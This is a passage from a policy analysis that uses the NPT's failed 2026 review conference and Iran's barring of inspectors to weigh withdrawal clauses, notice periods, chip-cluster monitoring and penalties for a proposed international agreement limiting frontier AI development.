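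The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision, but Russia and China objected to taking them out of the package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) says Iran also helped block a decision on the review process. The conference therefore adopted no substantive decisions and nothing on withdrawal.

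The conflict over Iran was the immediate cause of the 11th Review Conference's failure, but it was about noncompliance and the attacks rather than Iran's threats to leave the treaty. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the two previous conferences also failed over a single regional issue. In 2015 the issue was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* finds a deeper cause in governments' growing tendency to treat disarmament, inspections and peaceful technology as separate obligations, when the treaty was meant to tie them together.

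Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the parties' legal obligations remained in force. The parties will hold a preparatory meeting in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal before then, they would have no agreed procedure for responding. The Security Council has promised to take up any such notice without delay, but Russia and China could veto any action it proposed.

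## What the case implies for exit rights in AI agreements

The NPT's parties have spent more than twenty years trying to attach conditions to an exit clause from the 1960s. Governments drafting an agreement on AI could settle exit conditions before anyone signs. As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement yet limited the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems companies can build.

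### What the existing texts provide

The United States and China held two summits in the autumn of 2026 that touched on AI. After the September meeting in Washington, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments". The two governments did agree that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

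*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calling it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release but could cause trouble in a treaty, because a clause modelled on Article X lets a state leave only over events related to the treaty's subject matter, and the parties would have to agree on what that was.

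Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how this would work. Either government could abandon such an understanding without telling anyone. The UN offers nothing firmer, since the scientific panel and regular dialogue on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 cannot restrict what developers build.

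The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, has an exit clause (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It barely applies to frontier development, because Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security.

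Under Article 35 of the convention, any party may leave "at any time" by notifying the Council's secretary general, and it doesn't have to give a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice received on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. The final clauses place no duties on a state that has left and provide for no response by the other parties.

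Stricter terms exist only in unofficial drafts, which have borrowed from the NPT since at least *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

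The proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². It would also monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A member could leave on grounds worded almost identically to those in Article X of the NPT, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This would include handing over or permanently disabling its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence.

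Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends much lighter terms. The agreement would run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, and a member could leave over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

| Text | Grounds for leaving | Notice | What continues after exit | How others may respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | 3 months | Liability for earlier breaches; the safeguards agreement lapses | The Security Council has promised to take up the notice; no agreed penalty |
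| Council of Europe convention | None needed | 3 to 4 months | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | As in the NPT | 12 months | The state has lost its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Sanctions, then sabotage or force, if it pursues superintelligence |
| Finke's proposal | Extraordinary events | 4 months | Nothing specified | Nothing specified; Finke expects mainly a loss of reputation |

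### When inspections stop but membership continues

All four texts tie their exit terms to a formal notice of withdrawal. Iran has never given such notice under the NPT. It passed a law suspending cooperation with inspectors in the summer of 2025, and the IAEA Board did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it in noncompliance. If Iran had announced its withdrawal instead, the Council's own promise would have required it to take up the matter without delay. Governments had therefore prepared a quicker response to lawful withdrawal than to unlawful conduct that was already doing much of the same damage.

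Russia did something similar with New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It announced in 2023 that it was suspending participation, but it remained a party until the treaty expired.

A delay of 15 months would matter even more in an AI agreement, because a banned training run can be short. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, which is a realistic rate in training, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster that small is fairly safe to leave alone. For 10,000 chips the sum is

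10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 202,000 seconds,

or a little over two days. The same cluster could repeat a run the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, in about nine days. An inspector who visited this cluster once a month, the IAEA's target for highly enriched uranium, could miss a run 12 times the limit.

An AI agreement should therefore treat a refusal of access as seriously as a notice of withdrawal. If a member kept monitors out of a large cluster for more than a few days, it would face the same consequences as if it had given notice, including the duty to give up chips.

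Under the MIRI draft, a member would have to answer a concern within five days and admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours of a decision to hold one, and the agreement's Executive Council could order a violator to give up hardware. But the Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

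An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. A majority decision would be harder to block, but also harder for a superpower to accept. The later draft partly compensates by letting the United States and China each run its own checks on the other. Even so, it would be safer if a refusal had consequences that no vote could stop.

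The rule would need an exception for sites under attack. Otherwise, a hostile government could push a member into breach by bombing it. The exception should cover only the damaged site, and only until inspectors can safely return, to prevent the kind of blanket refusal that Iran has tried.

### What a notice period is for

Inspections are supposed to continue during the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal, but Iran could give notice with most inspectors already gone. North Korea had expelled inspectors before it announced its withdrawal in 2003, and it counted the days of notice it had served in 1993 towards the three months.

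Two drafting changes would deal with this. A day would count towards the notice period only if monitors had full access that day, and a state that suspended or retracted its notice would have to start the period again. Under these rules, Iran could not have completed a lawful withdrawal in late 2026 without first letting the inspectors back in. A government that does not care about legality would ignore the rules, as North Korea ignored the three-month notice period. Iran has more reason to care, because Russia's supply of fuel to the Bushehr power plant depends on Iran's legal position.

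The length of the notice period is harder to settle because AI capabilities improve quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) over a notice period of *m* months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

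| Notice period | Growth at METR's pace | A 27-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (NPT) | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 4 months (Finke) | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues) | 10 times | about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks |

These figures describe unrestrained progress by companies free to do research and keep buying chips. METR's trend indicates how far a member might fall behind a rival outside the agreement while waiting for its withdrawal notice to expire, but not how fast a state leaving the agreement could rebuild. That state would start from whatever chips, staff and models it still had. It might progress much more slowly than the trend if it had surrendered its chips, or faster at first if it could repeat methods others had already worked out.

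Finke's four months come from that worry. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a frontier training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice on the first day would be free again by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is shorter than the notice in most agreements. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 that political scientists had analysed. (The same paper gives the NPT's period as six months, which is a mistake.)

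Scher and colleagues chose 12 months for the opposite reason, to give the remaining members time to see the chips removed. The two periods protect different parties, and no single length can protect both. The case that concerns Finke, in which an outsider is about to overtake the members, might be better handled without an exit. All the members would face the same problem and could raise the training limit together.

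That would leave withdrawal for states with a grievance of their own, and for them the longer period makes sense. But three months' notice would already give Iran's enemies a deadline for attacking it, and a year would give them more time to prepare. Letting the period end as soon as inspectors certify that the chips are gone would reward cooperation and shorten the time in which the withdrawing state might be attacked.

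Another option comes from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a state that is at war when its 12-month notice period ends stays bound until the fighting stops. Such a clause would weaken Iran's latest threat, Mohsen Rezaei's suggestion that it might leave if hostilities resumed. But the clause would also bind a state for as long as its enemies kept attacking, so a government that fears attack would probably refuse to sign.

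### Responses agreed in advance

North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the treaty won it talks with the United States before anyone had decided what the penalty for withdrawing should be. In 2025, Britain, France and Germany already had a procedure they could use against Iran. Under snapback, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's supporters had to win the vote.

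An AI agreement could copy that design. Once a member gave notice of withdrawal, the others would stop exporting AI chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing to it after 30 days unless the members voted to continue. The departing state would have to win votes to keep its supplies, and nobody would need to assemble a coalition to punish it.

Snapback still depended on Britain, France or Germany to start it, and they had to decide whether to use it before it expired. In an AI agreement, the notice of withdrawal should itself start the 30-day countdown, and the procedure should have no expiry date.

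The penalties would also have to end once the state complied again, because a threat needs to come with an assurance that compliance will be met with relief. Iran had less to gain from cooperating once sanctions returned, and it abandoned the Cairo arrangement on inspections.

No clause can stop governments from bargaining. The United States would have wanted North Korea's plutonium freeze in 1994 whatever the NPT said about withdrawal. But drafters can avoid encouraging states to seek concessions by threatening to leave. The notes to the MIRI draft say that a departing state that wants to avoid Protective Actions would have to negotiate "separately" with interested parties. That leaves room for the kind of bilateral deal North Korea obtained.

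A standing procedure for security complaints, open to any member at any time, would help more than a ban on concessions, because a state should not have to announce its departure to get a hearing.

### What a departing member can keep

If Iran left the NPT, suppliers could demand little back, because it built its own centrifuges. In an AI agreement, almost every member would depend on imports for the most advanced chips, because only a few countries can make them. A duty to return or disable those chips on withdrawal would therefore apply to equipment that others had supplied.

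Scher and colleagues list several ways to make such a duty enforceable:

- The United States and China could install "killswitches" in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's.
- New chips could need a licence that several governments renew. If a state left, the others would stop renewing and its chips would stop working.
- Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them.

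The draft requires none of these and relies instead on removing chips during the notice period. The licence is probably the most useful of the three, because it would work even if the departing state refused all cooperation. No government had a comparable way to stop Iran's enrichment, and the United States and Israel turned to sabotage and bombing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one of the draft's alternatives to military conflict. A licence that lapses would do more to avoid such conflict than a promise to dismantle.

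It would also create a new kind of leverage. A government that can switch off a rival's data centres can threaten to do so in a dispute about tariffs, and by the time such an agreement existed, those data centres might be running banks and hospitals. Requiring several governments to refuse renewal would reduce the risk, though two superpowers that distrust each other might still consider it too high.

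Knowledge is much harder to recover than hardware. A trained model is a file, and inspectors could not confirm that a departing state had deleted every copy. Its researchers would also keep what they had learned. A promise not to use shared technology after leaving is still worth including in an agreement, because breaking it would give the other members grounds to respond, but they could rarely verify compliance.

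An AI agreement's original text should include any duties that apply when a state leaves, such as surrendering its chips. The NPT's parties have tried to add exit duties since 2004 and have faced the partly justified objection that they are rewriting the bargain. A state that knew about the duties when it joined can't raise that objection later.

### Safety for sites under inspection

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 damaged nuclear sites under inspection and ended most of the monitoring. Iran's parliament then made protection from attack a condition for letting inspectors back.

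The MIRI draft cites those strikes as a precedent for its Protective Actions, which members could take against each other as well as against outsiders. A member would need credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, would normally have to try sanctions or the Security Council first, and could not use the action as a pretext for changing a government. The Executive Council would review each action, and members could complain about misuse.

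But the review would come after the attack, and any member could act on its own judgement. The other members, including the one attacked, would agree not to regard a proper Protective Action as a provocation. Iran's response in 2025 suggests that this agreement would not last long, because a government whose monitored data centre has just been attacked is likely to stop disclosing where its others are.

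The agreement therefore needs a promise that members will not attack any site where monitors have full access. A promise limited to members in good standing would not be enough. It would not have covered Iran, which the IAEA Board found in noncompliance the day before Israel attacked. Protecting each monitored site gives even a state with a poor record a reason to open its sites one by one. A cheating state could shelter a site by admitting monitors, but the monitors would then be able to see what it was doing there.

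Such a promise would bind only members. Israel has never joined the NPT, so a similar rule in that treaty would not have restrained it.

### When the strongest member wants to leave

Iran is a middling power that its enemies can bomb and its trading partners can cut off. The state most likely to threaten to leave an AI agreement may be the United States or China, and no one could bomb either country or cut off its trade without suffering intolerable harm in return. Finke assumes that great powers would be bound by "only minor material factors" and would comply mostly to protect their reputations.

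Such a state risks little by leaving, so others would believe its threat. The American threat in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, which worked, is a closer parallel than Iran's threats. The United States has also carried out such threats, leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and the Paris climate agreement twice.

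The US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal may be the most instructive event in the Iranian case for an AI agreement. The United States was the strongest party, and the others could neither punish it for leaving nor replace what it had offered Iran. About 14 months later, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits.

The United States would have a stronger reason to stay in an AI agreement with China than Iran has to stay in the NPT, because China would almost certainly resume development if the United States left, whereas Iran's neighbours would still be bound by the treaty. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months, so a president who withdrew would be exchanging a verified halt on both sides for a race with a narrow lead. That would be unattractive to a president who thinks the race is dangerous, but less so to one who doubts the danger or expects the lead to grow. Fixed trade penalties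 would do little to change the second president's mind. Chip licences that need Chinese approval might, but Washington would have to accept them first.

AI training is also easier to restart than uranium enrichment. Iran's bombed plants need new buildings and centrifuges, but chips that have run permitted models under supervision for years can start training a new one as soon as their owner loads different software. The earlier calculation suggests that a large cluster could pass the draft's limit within days. If the chips stay where they are, a notice period of any plausible length gives little protection once it ends. This strengthens the argument for removing or locking the chips, and weakens any comparison with the months or years of warning that negotiators have sometimes had with nuclear programmes.

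Iran's nuclear programme belongs to the state, whereas private companies hold most of the capability in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Those people can change employers or countries. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to get the limits relaxed. A government might therefore face far more domestic pressure to leave an agreement than Iran's leaders have faced from members of parliament, and it might be unable to guarantee that every firm would comply while it stayed in.

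If a company demanded withdrawal, foreign governments would also have to judge whether the state itself had decided to leave, much as they have had to when Iranian members of parliament called for leaving the NPT. Private ownership helps a government that intends to comply, because it can inspect its own firms more freely than foreigners can inspect a military programme.

These differences matter more for some proposals than for others. Continuous monitoring and protection for inspected sites would be useful no matter which member threatened to leave. Trade penalties would restrain most members, but probably not the two most important ones.

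### Would anyone sign?

Strict exit terms may keep states from joining. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would have to give up or disable every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, along with its chipmaking equipment, before it could leave. It would leave weaker than if it had never joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Finke adds that governments will probably change their minds about AI more quickly than about other subjects, and so will want a believable way to leave. A government that feels trapped may violate the agreement instead. This is the general argument for flexible treaties, and it is stronger for a technology that nobody can forecast well.

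But a treaty can also attract members by requiring little of them. States can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention for any reason in under four months, and it does not limit frontier development. If an agreement did set limits but let a departing member keep its chips and shut out monitors, the other members would have only a weak reason to limit their own development before anyone left.

Drafters can be less strict about the grounds for leaving, which seem to matter least among the exit terms. Article X lets each state judge its own grounds, and since June 2025 Iran has had grounds that fit the wording well, yet it has stayed. An AI agreement could let states leave without giving reasons, as the European convention does, with little loss.

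Monitoring during the notice period should also be a small burden for an honest member, because it would already be accepting the same monitors. A superpower would object more to surrendering chips, but negotiators could make that easier to accept by limiting how long the commitment lasts. West Germany and Italy accepted the NPT partly because its original term was 25 years. Finke's five-year limit would let a government try strict rules without accepting them permanently.

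A fixed term gives governments leverage when renewal is due. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal gave it more leverage because the NPT's parties had to decide on the treaty's extension two years later. A government that wanted concessions from an AI agreement could wait for the renewal and refuse to sign, without breaking any rule. Companies could also prepare to resume training as the date approached. Even with these risks, a fixed term is better than a permanent treaty that neither the United States nor China will join.

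Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, because states have disputed the use of such clauses in the past. Iran's conduct is a reason to keep one, because Iran has had a lawful way out since 1970 and has preferred to stay in and bar the inspectors. Without an exit clause, every discontented member would have the same incentive to stay and bar inspectors, and the other members would not get a withdrawal notice as a warning.
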